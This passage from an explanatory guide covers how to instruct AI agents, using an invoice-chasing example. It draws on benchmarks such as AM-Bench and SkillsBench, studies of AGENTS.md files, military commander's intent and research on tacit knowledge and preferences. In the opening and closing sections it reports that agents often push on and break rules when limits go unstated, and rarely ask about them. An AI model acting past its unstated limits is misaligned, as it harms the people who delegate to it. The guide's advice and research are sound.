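| Limits missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates are generous because they assume that the principal answers completely and ignore any rule the agent broke before asking. Estimated success is still less than half the level agents reached with full instructions. Agents asked in only 27% of incomplete runs under the NullClaw harness and in 9% to 11% under the other three.

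When agents can get answers to their questions, they do better with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one. An agent with no goal is more likely to notice the gap and ask, whereas an agent with a vague goal can pick a plausible reading and carry on. "Chase the overdue invoices" is vague but gives the agent enough to start work, so the owner shouldn't count on the agent to ask about what she left out.

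Agents asked least often about limits, so Huang and colleagues advise a principal who is short of time to state the limits first, then the desired result, then the inputs. They did not test this advice, but it makes sense if the limits protect something valuable, because an agent will usually keep going when it hasn't been told a limit, whereas it will often stop if it lacks a goal.

### Which facts are worth writing down

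Experience with coding agents suggests that the owner should write down the facts about her customers that the agent needs and lacks, rather than everything she knows. Programmers often keep a file, commonly named AGENTS.md, that describes a project for a coding agent to read before it starts work. The Decoder's *Context files for coding agents often don't help* reports that in tests by researchers at ETH Zurich, files generated by a language model made results worse in five of eight settings and raised costs by more than 20%. The agents followed the files, but unnecessary requirements added work without helping them solve the problem. Files written by people raised the success rate by about four percentage points on average, and were worthwhile mainly when they supplied something the model had not learned in training.

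The evidence on cost is mixed. The software engineer Addy Osmani, in *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, describes another experiment, by Lulla and colleagues, who ran an agent on 124 real code changes with and without such a file. With the file, the median running time fell by nearly 29% and the agent wrote nearly 17% fewer tokens. These figures don't measure whether the code was right, so they do not conflict with the small effect on success. Whether a file saves an agent some searching or gives it extra work presumably depends on what is in it.

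The owner can therefore ask whether the agent could find each fact in the files it already has. Customers' addresses, amounts and due dates are in the ledger, so copying them out would waste her time. But no file records the week she waits, or an extra month she promised by phone.

The conflict between the ledger and the bank is easier to overlook. The agent can see both records, and each looks authoritative, but only the owner knows about the ledger's delay. If she doesn't tell the agent which to trust, it may spend effort comparing them and still choose the wrong one, or it may never check the bank's record.

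### Why soldiers state the purpose

The "goal" in AM-Bench is a result, such as a number in a file, and does not include the principal's reason for wanting it. An agent needs that reason most when something happens that the instruction does not cover. Armies have long thought about this problem, because their plans often fail soon after fighting starts and subordinates may have no way to ask for new orders.

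The US Army's 2019 manual on mission command defines the commander's intent as a clear and concise expression of an operation's purpose and the conditions the commander wants to exist when it ends. A subordinate who knows both can act towards them without further orders when the plan no longer fits. Orders should describe the results and leave the method to the subordinate. They should also omit anything that standard procedures already cover, which is close to what the ETH researchers found about files for coding agents.

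As an example, the manual quotes Ulysses Grant's April 1864 letter to William Sherman during the American Civil War. Grant wanted all parts of the Union army to work together. He told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the enemy's resources, but left the method to him and asked for his plan. Sherman worked out from the common purpose that his campaign had to stop Johnston from sending troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general, and replied that he would keep Johnston too busy to do so.

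Subordinates don't always manage this. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, studied four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander received an order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write their own order based on it, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write plans and brief him on them.

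The researchers then gave the officers two situation reports describing events that the plans had not anticipated. In one, a company could no longer carry out its mission but could still help achieve the battalion commander's wider aim. In the other, the company had completed its mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The researchers designed both so that the statement of intent contained enough information for a good decision. Each battalion commander described the response he would expect, and later judged whether his company commanders' answers matched it.

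The company commander's decision matched what the battalion commander expected in 17 of 32 cases, or 53%. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected decision by luck. In another three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Without these six, 11 matches remain, or 34% of all cases. Company commanders who had served longer under the same battalion commander did not appear to do better, although their time with him ranged from one week to 21 months.

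The company commanders who matched had referred to the statement of intent, and the others generally had not. Some of those who did not match kept to their assigned mission after a major event elsewhere had put the wider aim at risk. Others understood a technical term such as "delay" differently from their superior, much as the owner and her agent might differ over "overdue". With only sixteen company commanders, the percentages are rough. All of them had a statement of intent, so the study does not show how much worse they would have done without one. But the results make it hard to believe that stating a purpose is enough to ensure that a subordinate acts on it.

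The wording and length of the statement may also matter. According to the army manual, an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, but the longest of the 97 that the psychologist Gary Klein collected in the early 1990s ran to 484 words. Shattuck describes a brigade commander whose long written statement consisted mostly of instructions for each unit. When a battalion commander asked for clarification, the brigade commander replied that if the battalion got its job wrong, another force would not be able to get through. Shattuck considered this spoken answer arguably the clearer statement of intent, and it gave the battalion commander a way to judge any change of plan.

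### Adding the goal and the facts to the invoice instruction

The owner's purpose is hard to guess. If she needed cash to pay wages next week, the agent would need to start with the largest debts. If she were tidying the accounts before selling the business, small old debts would matter as much as large ones. If she had decided to drop customers who always pay late, a stern letter would do no harm. In fact, she wants the money soon but cares more about keeping her regular customers, so she has to tell the agent which aim comes first.

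She adds these lines after "Chase the overdue invoices", with the names of the two customers who need special treatment:

> I want to be paid soon, but I would rather wait for a regular customer to pay than lose their business. Draft a reminder for each customer with an overdue invoice, and list any customers you left out and why. An invoice is overdue a week after its due date. If the ledger and the bank records differ, go by the bank records, because the ledger runs two days behind. Marsh Joinery has until 30 November to pay. Dale Interiors is disputing its last delivery.

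Suppose the agent then finds an email from a regular customer whose accounts department rejected the invoice because it had the wrong order number. The owner did not know about the email and wrote nothing about such cases. If the agent followed her instruction literally, it would write a reminder, which would annoy the customer and bring in no money, since his accounts department still could not pay. To serve her purpose, the agent should instead draft a corrected invoice with a short apology, and explain on its list why it did not write a reminder.

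The agent can't decide every case from the purpose alone. If another customer offers to pay 80% of his bill today provided she writes off the rest, accepting would bring in money soon and might please him, but she hasn't told the agent whether she can afford the loss.

The owner can adapt Shattuck and Woods's method to check whether the agent has understood her. Before the agent drafts anything, she invents two or three awkward cases, writes down what she would want done in each, and asks the agent what it would do. She should compare its decisions with her own, since some of the battalion commanders accepted answers that only sounded right. If the agent would still send a reminder to the customer whose order number is wrong, she can add a sentence to the purpose, such as "A reminder is only useful if the customer can pay."

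## Putting an expert's unspoken knowledge into words

The owner wrote down the ledger's delay and the extra month because she was aware that she knew about them. She also picks up warning signs in her customers' emails without noticing that she does, so she wouldn't think to write them down. Researchers who study surgeons and other experts have developed interview methods that bring out some of this knowledge. Several studies from 2026 test whether written know-how helps an AI agent.

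### Why experts leave out steps

A beginner thinks about each step of a task. After years of practice, an expert combines the steps and performs them largely without conscious attention, so she no longer thinks of some of them when she describes the task. The training company MindEdge cites research by George Velmahos and colleagues in which surgeons teaching medical students tended to describe their visible actions and omit key parts of how they decided what to do.

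According to Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, experts in various fields often omit critical information about their judgments and decisions. To measure such omissions, researchers for *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed the same experts to find out how much more they could say about the procedure. MindEdge attributes to Clark the claim that experts can't tell you 70% of what they do, and other writers on surgical training put the omitted share at 50–75%.

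These percentages are a poor guide to other jobs, because surgeons perform practised physical procedures and because the result depends on how finely the researchers divide the work. A surgeon who mentions four steps out of ten has omitted 60%. If the researchers split two of the missing steps into three each, she has omitted 71%, though her account is the same. The word "can't" is also too strong. When an interview recovers a missing step, the expert was able to state it once someone asked the right question, and Collins calls such knowledge relational.

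People also overestimate how much of their meaning gets across, even when they could easily say the rest. In 1990, Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student in psychology at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to name half the songs, according to *Tappers and Listeners*, an online summary. A page of the same title from The Pastor's Workshop reports that listeners named three of the 120 songs tapped, or 2.5%. The tappers presumably heard the melody in their heads as they tapped, but the listeners heard only the taps.

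The experiment shows that people can badly misjudge how clear a message is when they know something the recipient doesn't, though it doesn't show how often written instructions fail, because tapping removes the melody and the words. The owner also knows more than the recipient when she rereads her own instruction, so someone who has never met her customers would be a better judge of whether it is clear.

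### What journal articles did not teach the builders of a laser

Even specialists writing for other specialists leave out things their readers need. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) gives the example of a group of laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, an electrical discharge through the gas usually collapses into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory had solved this problem by 1968 by sending very short pulses across the laser's axis, but it did not announce the device until 1970. The laser suited a study of how knowledge spreads because anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days, and it was obvious whether a copy worked.

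In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins recalls that the journals contained very good information about how to build the laser, but nobody made one work without spending time in a laboratory that already had a working one. People who relied on articles built something that only looked like a laser. Getting the information through a middleman did not work either.

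A later case shows in more detail what personal contact can supply. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes attempts to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. The usual measure is the quality factor, which is higher the longer the vibrations last. Over about twenty years, a Moscow team had reported values of up to 400 million, while nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. Physicists from Glasgow visited Moscow in 1998, and a member of the Moscow team worked in Glasgow that year and again in 1999. During his second visit, the Glasgow group measured a value above 100 million.

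The Glasgow group learned several things by watching him. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run, but he pumped for half as long because a poorer vacuum was good enough for exploratory runs. He hung the crystal from a much shorter thread, which wasted fewer attempts. A published diagram had shown a short thread, but readers could easily have thought it wasn't drawn to scale. He also kept making tiny adjustments for days, whereas the Glasgow physicists had been tempted to accept a result that stayed the same for a morning.

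Each of these lessons can be stated in a sentence, yet people can still fail to pass them on. One reason, which Collins calls mismatched salience, is that the expert doesn't realise the other person needs to be told something, and the other person doesn't know what to ask. An owner might likewise never think to mention that some good customers respond only to the third reminder.

### Interviewing an expert about a hard case

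In the 1970s and 1980s, developers of expert systems tried to capture specialists' knowledge in if-then rules. An engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote rules, ran the program and came back to ask about its mistakes. This work was so slow that developers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. An AI agent needs much less from the specialist, because it can read ordinary prose and can already do most routine steps. An interviewer can therefore concentrate on the decisions that a specialist would make differently from a competent outsider.

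Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for studying the decisions behind skilled work. Global Cognition, a website about thinking skills, cites a count of more than 100 variants. They generally start with background reading, then use interviews or other techniques to draw out what experts know, and then analyse the results. Militello (2026) describes a simplified set of methods that she helped to develop for practitioners who have not studied psychology. A version for writing an agent's instructions might have five steps:

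1. Pick a difficult case from the past in which experience made a difference. A routine case will probably produce a routine description.
2. Go through the case in order and mark each point at which the expert could have done something else.
3. At each of these points, ask what she saw or heard that led to her decision.
4. Ask what a competent newcomer would have done. If the answer is the same, the agent probably doesn't need the instruction.
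5. Write down the differences and test them on another case.

Records of the case can help the expert remember it. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021) used video clips in interviews with nine specialists about heart bypass operations and identified 137 separate mental processes. The owner could use old emails instead of video.

Suppose her assistant asks about a furniture shop that went out of business last year. The shop had always paid on time, but then it answered a payment reminder with a two-line email. She phoned the same day and arranged weekly payments, so she recovered most of the money before the shop closed. When the assistant asks how she knew the shop was in trouble, she says the reply was short and gave no payment date. But many honest customers write such replies, so the assistant opens the shop's earlier emails and asks her what was different this time.

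| What the owner did | What she had noticed | What a newcomer would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Treated the reply as a warning | The shop's director wrote it, although his bookkeeper had always answered before | Taken it as a promise to pay |
| Looked up recent orders | The shop had halved its orders two months running | Looked only at the overdue invoice |
| Phoned that afternoon | In her experience, other customers with these signs had soon closed | Waited a week and sent another reminder |

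The owner thinks the change of writer was the important sign, so the assistant drafts a rule: "If someone new replies about an invoice, tell the owner and do not send another reminder." He then tries it on another customer's old emails. There, too, a director had answered in place of the bookkeeper, but only because she was on holiday, and the customer paid two days later. The owner says that she wouldn't have worried about that customer because its orders were normal. She had mentioned the orders in the interview without realising how much she relied on them. She therefore adds these lines to "Chase the overdue invoices":

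> If a customer who usually pays on time has cut back their orders and someone new replies about the invoice, do not send another reminder. Tell me the same day, because they may be running out of money.

The test matters because people can give a convincing reason for a decision without knowing whether that reason actually led to it. The owner may also have a clearer memory of the shop that closed than of customers who showed the same signs and paid. It takes many new cases to show that a rule is reliable, although one can be enough to expose a bad rule.

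### Whether written know-how helps an agent

People often give an agent this kind of know-how in a skill, a folder of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, templates or examples, which the agent can open when a task calls for it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, with and without skills that contributors had taken from public collections or based on their own experience. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science, 12.6 in office work and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues think skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in models' training data.

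The average probably overstates how much a typical skill helps, because reviewers rejected proposed tasks where skills made no measurable difference. The tasks also came with skills that suited them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used 84 tasks from the benchmark and found that performance dropped when agents had to decide for themselves which skills to load, or had to find the right ones among irrelevant skills.

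Instruction files for coding agents have improved success rates much less. The ETH Zurich tests in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) included 138 tasks from 12 little-known software projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised success by 2.4 points on average, an increase that could easily be due to chance and is smaller than the four points The Decoder reported. Agents generally followed the files. For example, they used one software tool 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But project overviews did not help them find the relevant code sooner.

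Know-how, like facts, seems worth writing down mainly when the agent lacks it and cannot easily find it. That may include a scientific procedure, but not a list of folders the agent can open itself. The owner's note about reduced orders probably qualifies, because the agent can see the orders but has no reason to connect them with a late payment.

*KUPAS MASTER* (2026) reports a test closer to the owner's interview. A Shanghai company turned work records and interviews with practitioners into rules, examples and skills for agents. A model on its own scored 70.63, a model that could search the raw material scored 79.75, and a model given the organised version scored 89.58. The company was testing its own product, and the scores do not separate the effect of the interviews from that of the records.

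### Guidance written by people and by models

A model can write its own instructions in seconds, but these have generally worked worse than instructions supplied by people. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with no guidance. The first three rows come from Li and colleagues, who had agents write skills before attempting each task, and the last comes from Gloaguen and colleagues.

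| Test | Guidance supplied by people | Guidance written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Skills, GPT-5.5 in Codex | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | +24.8 | −11.5 |
| Instruction files, average of four coding agents | +2.4 | −2.0 |

Li and colleagues found that some of the agents' skills contained mistakes stated with confidence, and that agents sometimes never opened the skills they had written. Writing the skills also took effort away from the task. The size of the loss is uncertain, because *SoK* (2026) reports a loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, which used different tasks and models. Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files written by stronger models were not consistently better.

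Guidance that people supply can also do harm. In SkillsBench, skills lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some of these skills prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure or replaced a better method that the agent would otherwise have used. Others recommended software that the agent could not debug when it failed. Short and medium-length skills raised success by 19.0 and 21.5 points, but the most comprehensive documentation raised it by only 0.7. These figures come from different tasks, so they do not prove that shortening a long document would improve it. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that the length of instruction files had no significant effect.

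The same text can help one agent and hinder another. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the 87 tasks with three models in three harnesses. On about 37% of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. A recommended procedure could hinder an agent that struggled to carry it out or adapt it. Cheng and colleagues advise skill writers to let agents change the procedure as long as they meet the task's requirements, and to say what to do when a step fails. The owner's new lines describe the signs and what she wants done about them, but they don't tell the agent how to search the accounts.

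Instructions also tend to accumulate. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 instruction files, which found that the files change through frequent small additions. The owner should delete old lines as well as add new ones. The line about Marsh Joinery's extra time, for example, will be out of date after 30 November.

### What an interview cannot recover

In his paper on sapphire, Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on through personal contact. Asking an expert about a hard case can recover only some of them.

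| Kind of knowledge | Example from the invoice case | Can an interview recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed: the expert keeps it back, or has no room to include it | The owner suspects that a customer is close to bankruptcy | Only if she is willing to say so |
| Mismatched salience: she doesn't know it needs saying, and nobody knows to ask | A change in who answers the emails | Often |
| Ostensive: people can grasp it only when someone shows them | What she means by a "firm but friendly" reminder | No, but she can point to one |
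| Unrecognised: she does something without knowing that it matters | She sends reminders on Tuesdays, and several customers happen to pay their suppliers on Wednesdays | Rarely, because she sees no reason to mention it |
| Uncognizable: people can do it without knowing how | Hearing when a polite phrase sounds like a threat | No |

Language models have already learned much of the last kind from text, though perhaps not what her customers would find rude.

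Knowledge that experts don't realise they have is harder to deal with. An apprentice who worked beside the owner might start sending reminders on Tuesdays too, without either of them realising that the day mattered. An agent with only her written instructions cannot pick up the habit, but a record of what she has done may reveal it.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compares two guides to tutoring mathematics, one drawn from interviews with experts and the other from records of experts' replies to pupils. For the first, earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and summarised in three steps how they respond to a pupil's mistake. For the second, Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write down how the experts think, based on 320 tutoring conversations that each included a novice's reply and an expert's. People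 who had never tutored mathematics then answered pupils' mistakes using one of the guides or no guide.

The novices without a guide scored an average of 0.84 points below the experts on a ten-point scale. The gap was 0.43 with the interview guide and disappeared with the guide from the conversations. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did no better than the interview guide, so the improvement came from the experts' behaviour and not just from the model's general knowledge.

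The guide from the conversations beat the interview guide mainly on how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. It had separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and for encouragement, whereas the interview guide only listed encouragement among many options. GPT-4o also did the scoring. When it wrote replies using the guide from the conversations, it rated them higher than those of the experts whose behaviour the guide was meant to capture. Its scores may therefore reflect warm phrasing more than good teaching. Still, the comparison suggests that the owner could learn something about her own habits by having an agent study the reminders she has already sent.

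## Using examples and past choices in place of description

An agent that studies the reminders the owner has already sent works from what she did rather than how she describes it. Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices show they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have refused but did not think to rule out. Her earlier bookings might have shown that she usually pays more to avoid long layovers.

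It isn't obvious in advance whether a description or a handful of past choices will convey a person's preferences better. A description can be as precise as its writer can make it, while a handful of choices is compatible with many different preferences. But people can often choose well without being able to say how they do it, which is known as Polanyi's paradox.

### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

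Ellis and Huang, economists at Monash University, compared the two sources in an online experiment with 267 adults in the United States. Participants first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and they could look back at their own choices while writing. Later they made 13 new choices themselves. They did not know that the researchers would use these to grade the agents, so they had no reason to stick to their instructions. Each participant's bonus came from a single lottery, chosen by either the participant or one of the agents, which gave participants a financial reason to write a useful prompt.

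The researchers set up two Claude Opus 4.5 agents for each person. One received her first 13 choices and the other received her prompt. The table shows how often these agents, and some variants, predicted her new choices.

| What the agent knew about the person | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The prompt she wrote | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
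| Her 13 choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over written prompts is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a question per person. It looks larger when compared with the accuracy of an agent that knows nothing about the person, which prompts improved by six points and choices by nine. Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model of risk-taking to each person's first 13 choices. It predicted 75% of the new ones, so Claude had probably extracted most of what those choices could reveal.

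An agent could match the prompt with two choices instead of all 13 if they came from the hard questions, in which the lotteries were close in value, or from a set designed to reveal known quirks in how people treat risk. Two easy questions, in which one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average, were not enough. Most people presumably answered these alike, so their answers revealed little about them. An old invoice that any sensible supplier would have handled the same way would likewise teach an agent little about this owner.

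### Why the prompts did worse

Claude's prompts help explain the gap. Claude had the same instructions and information as the subjects, but an agent given its prompts did significantly better than one given theirs. The difference between that agent and one given the choices themselves was small enough to be chance. A written description could therefore carry nearly all the useful information, but the subjects' descriptions did not. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, or roughly forty words, while Claude's averaged 1,546. The subjects used words such as "highest" and "chance" far more often than Claude, which more often wrote "expected" and "value".

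Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. But the prompts were short, and some people may not have tried very hard. They had to spend only a minute on the page, and they could have listed their 13 choices in the prompt. An owner in a hurry may also be tempted to put in little effort. If effort is the problem, another half hour or a good interviewer would help her, but neither would help much with something she cannot express.

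Some evidence from the experiment favours the first explanation. To take an example with invented prizes, suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, implies that she should not switch. Many people do switch, and the experiment gave each person four opportunities to show patterns of this kind. Among people who showed none, choices had no significant advantage over prompts. Each additional pattern lowered the success of the agent given the prompt by 4.1 points, compared with 2.6 points for the agent given the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show these patterns have more complicated preferences, which take more words to describe but still show up in what they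 choose.

The researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and found a similar gap between choices and people's prompts. But prompts that GPT-5.4 wrote from the choices reached only 71%, no better than people's own. It reached 74% with Claude's prompts, so it could use a better description than the one it wrote. An owner who asks a model to describe her habits from old letters should therefore read the description critically, and perhaps ask a second model for another.

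Lotteries are also an unusually favourable case for learning from choices. The new questions closely resembled the old ones, and each screen showed everything relevant to the decision. The owner's past letters, by contrast, don't mention that she once promised a customer extra time by phone, so an agent could misread her patience with him as a general policy.

### People misjudge which method suits them

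The agent given a subject's past choices did better than the one given their prompt for 46% of subjects, worse for 28% and equally well for 27%. Before making their new choices, subjects also had to decide which agent would act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better one, which is not reliably more than the 50% expected by chance. Most subjects picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. On average, those who picked the agent given the prompt expected it to do better, but it did worse.

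*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people can also be wrong about what matters to them. In the study, 50 people who handle email at work compared pairs of situations and picked the one in which they would rather have an AI draft the reply. They later ranked urgency as the most important of four factors, but urgency did not predict their choices at all, while the effort of writing the reply did. A rule that weighted the factors by these rankings predicted 57.7% of the 750 choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule with equal weights and 61.3% for one with weights taken from the choices.

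These differences are small, and the last figure is probably too high because Lai and colleagues derived those weights from the same choices. People also ranked effort almost as highly as urgency. Still, the study gives the owner a reason to check how she describes herself. If she says she is stricter about large debts, her last twenty reminders can show whether she is.

### What a system learned from good workers' conversations

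Each agent in the lottery experiment learned from one person's choices, but a system can also learn from many people and pass on the habits of the best. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by online chat for a business software company. An AI firm trained a tool on many past chats, each labelled with results such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. Training gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The tool suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore.

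The tool learned from the chats, so the best workers did not have to explain what they did. Much of it would have been hard to put into words, such as when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer. Because workers received the tool at different times, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare those who had it with those still waiting. On average, the tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more per hour. The most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

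This pattern fits the idea that the tool passed the best workers' practice on to everyone else, and so does the text of the chats. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the writing of high- and low-skilled workers was 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because the topics customers raised may also have changed. When the tool broke down, workers who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they received it. This improvement appeared among those who had followed its suggestions closely, so they had probably learned from it, but breakdowns were rare and the estimates are imprecise.

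Imitation does not explain all of the gains, because the tool also linked to technical documents and its developers trained it separately to prefer replies that expressed empathy. It ran on GPT-3, so the size of the gains is a poor guide to what current models could achieve. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a later field experiment at Alibaba, in which an AI tool shortened customer-service chats and raised customers' ratings but did not reduce how often customers came back within three days. A good worker's manner may be easier to copy than her ability to diagnose the customer's problem.

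The software company also had a large archive and knew how each chat had turned out, while a small business owner may have a few dozen letters and no record of which worked. Before giving old letters to an agent, she should at least remove those she regrets and note which customers paid and which remained customers.

### Choosing examples that differ in the right way

A few examples can be enough if each one rules out a wrong interpretation. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with arithmetic. If someone shows a model that 0 and 0 give 0, the rule could be addition, subtraction or multiplication, and repeating the example a hundred times would not settle it. A single example in which 5 and 3 give 8 would rule out subtraction and multiplication.

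The researchers then tested two Qwen language models on two more natural tasks. One paired countries with sports, and the other paired companies with people such as their founders. In each task, the model saw example pairs and had to complete a new one. Some sets contained ambiguous examples, which fitted several possible rules, and others contained identifying examples, which pointed more clearly to one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

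| Task and model | 2 ambiguous | 8 ambiguous | 2 identifying | 8 identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, larger model | 27 | 20 | 42 | 60 |
| Sports, smaller model | 12 | 16 | 18 | 56 |
| People, larger model | 71 | 65 | 94 | 85 |
| People, smaller model | 74 | 82 | 91 | 99 |

In every row, two identifying examples did better than eight ambiguous ones. Adding more ambiguous examples helped the smaller model a little and made the larger one slightly worse. Adding more identifying examples usually helped, except on the people task with the larger model. The sets were small, with ten pairs of each kind per task, so the exact figures matter less than the consistent advantage of the identifying examples.

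Suppose the owner picks the three most recent letters in her folder to show an agent how she writes to customers. All are friendly first reminders to regular customers who owed less than £500. The agent can't tell whether she was friendly because the customers were regular, because these were first reminders, because the sums were small, or because she is always friendly. It could learn more from three letters that differed in these respects.

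| Customer | Reminder | Amount owed | What the owner wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | First | £300 | Friendly, with no date for payment |
| Regular | Third | £350 | Firm, with a date for payment |
| New | First | £4,000 | Friendly, with no date for payment |

The first two letters differ only in the number of reminders, which is probably why the tone changed. The third letter was friendly even though the customer was new and the debt was large, which suggests that neither of those facts makes her take a firm tone.

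Counting the rules that fit each set of letters shows the gain. Each letter is either friendly or firm, and the customer, the reminder and the amount each have two possible values (amounts are either small or large). If the tone depends on at most one of these three features, eight rules are possible: always friendly, always firm, and two for each feature. Four of these rules fit the three similar letters, but only one fits the three contrasting letters.

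The calculation assumes a simple rule. If the tone could depend on any combination of the three features, there would be 256 possible rules. The similar letters would leave 128 of them and the contrasting letters 32. The letters do not show, for example, how she would write a third reminder to a new customer. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that a finite set of examples is almost never enough to learn a task without some prior assumptions. A language model has learned many such assumptions from other business letters, but she may not share them. A sentence of description can fill the gap in fewer words than another five letters.

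### How an accidental feature gets copied

Examples also contain details that the person who chose them did not mean to teach. *Predicting is not Understanding* describes pictures in which cars appear in cities and birds in nature. A system trained on these pictures could label them correctly using only the background, but it would then mislabel a picture of a pigeon in a street.

The owner's three most recent letters have the same problem. She wrote them in the same week in December and asked for payment within ten days because the office was about to close for Christmas. They also list a bank account she has since closed. An agent that copied these letters could demand payment within ten days all year and tell customers to pay into the closed account. The first mistake is harder to notice, since ten days is an ordinary deadline.

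Choosing letters from different months makes it less likely that they share such a detail. The owner can also tell the agent what to ignore. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that systems trained to learn from examples in their input tended to rely on accidental features, and that marking those features improved the results. The researchers trained those systems specially for simple sorting tasks, so the benefit may not carry over to a language model that writes letters, but a one-sentence warning is easy to add.

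Before the agent drafts anything, the owner can also ask it to list the rules it has drawn from the letters. If the list includes "ask for payment within ten days", the owner can cross it out. This check can miss some rules, because a model can follow a pattern without listing it.

### When to describe and when to show

Whether to describe or show depends on what the owner wants to get across.

| What the agent needs | Better method | Reason |
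|---|---|---|
| The tone of a firm reminder | Show | She recognises it but can't define it |
| How she weighs a customer's excuse | Show, then describe | She considers several details together and may misreport which ones matter |
| The week she waits before chasing | Describe | One sentence settles it |
| Marsh Joinery's extra time | Describe | No old letter mentions it |
| What to do if a customer offers goods in place of money | Describe | It has never happened, so there is nothing to show |

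Examples are especially useful when the owner uses a word in her own way. In another test, Tong and colleagues gave models sums in which a multiplication sign stood where a plus sign belonged. The models' confidence in the right answer recovered as the number of examples grew if every example had the same wrong sign, but stayed low if the signs varied from one example to the next. If the owner's idea of "firm" is milder than most people's, a few letters labelled "firm" could teach the agent her meaning, as long as she applies the label consistently.

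The owner's past choices are a bad guide when she wants to change her ways. Ellis and Huang point out that what people say and what they do may differ because of present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. Suppose the owner has always put off writing to one customer because he is a friend. An agent that learned from her record would put it off too, even though she may be delegating the job so that someone finally writes to him. In such a case, she has to tell the agent what she wants.

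If she gives the agent both a description and examples, the two may conflict. Ellis and Huang looked at the lottery questions on which a person's prompt and her choices led to different predictions. When an agent had both sources, it followed the prompt 67% of the time if it ran on Claude and 49% of the time if it ran on GPT-5.4. The owner shouldn't leave this to the model. She attaches the three contrasting letters and adds these lines to "Chase the overdue invoices":

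> Match the tone of the three attached letters. Be friendly in a first or second reminder and firm from the third, whether the customer is new or regular. Take dates, amounts and bank details from my current records, not from the letters. If a letter conflicts with these instructions, follow the instructions.

Since people are poor judges of which method works for them, she could also run a small version of the experiment. She would hold back five old cases, have the agent draft a reminder for each, once from the description alone and once from the letters alone, and compare both sets with what she sent. Five cases would be too few to detect a difference as small as the one Ellis and Huang found, but she would probably notice if one set of drafts was consistently too harsh.

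## Setting limits on what the agent may do

The owner has never had to tell a bookkeeper not to delete old records or move money out of the bank, so she can easily forget to state these limits when she writes instructions for an agent. She is also unlikely to notice the omission from the result, because the AM-Bench tests showed that an agent can finish the job without knowing the limits.

A person delegating a task to an agent can't list everything she doesn't want it to do, so she has to identify the few actions that could do serious harm and decide which of those she can safely rely on instructions alone to prevent.

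### How agents behave when the target is vague

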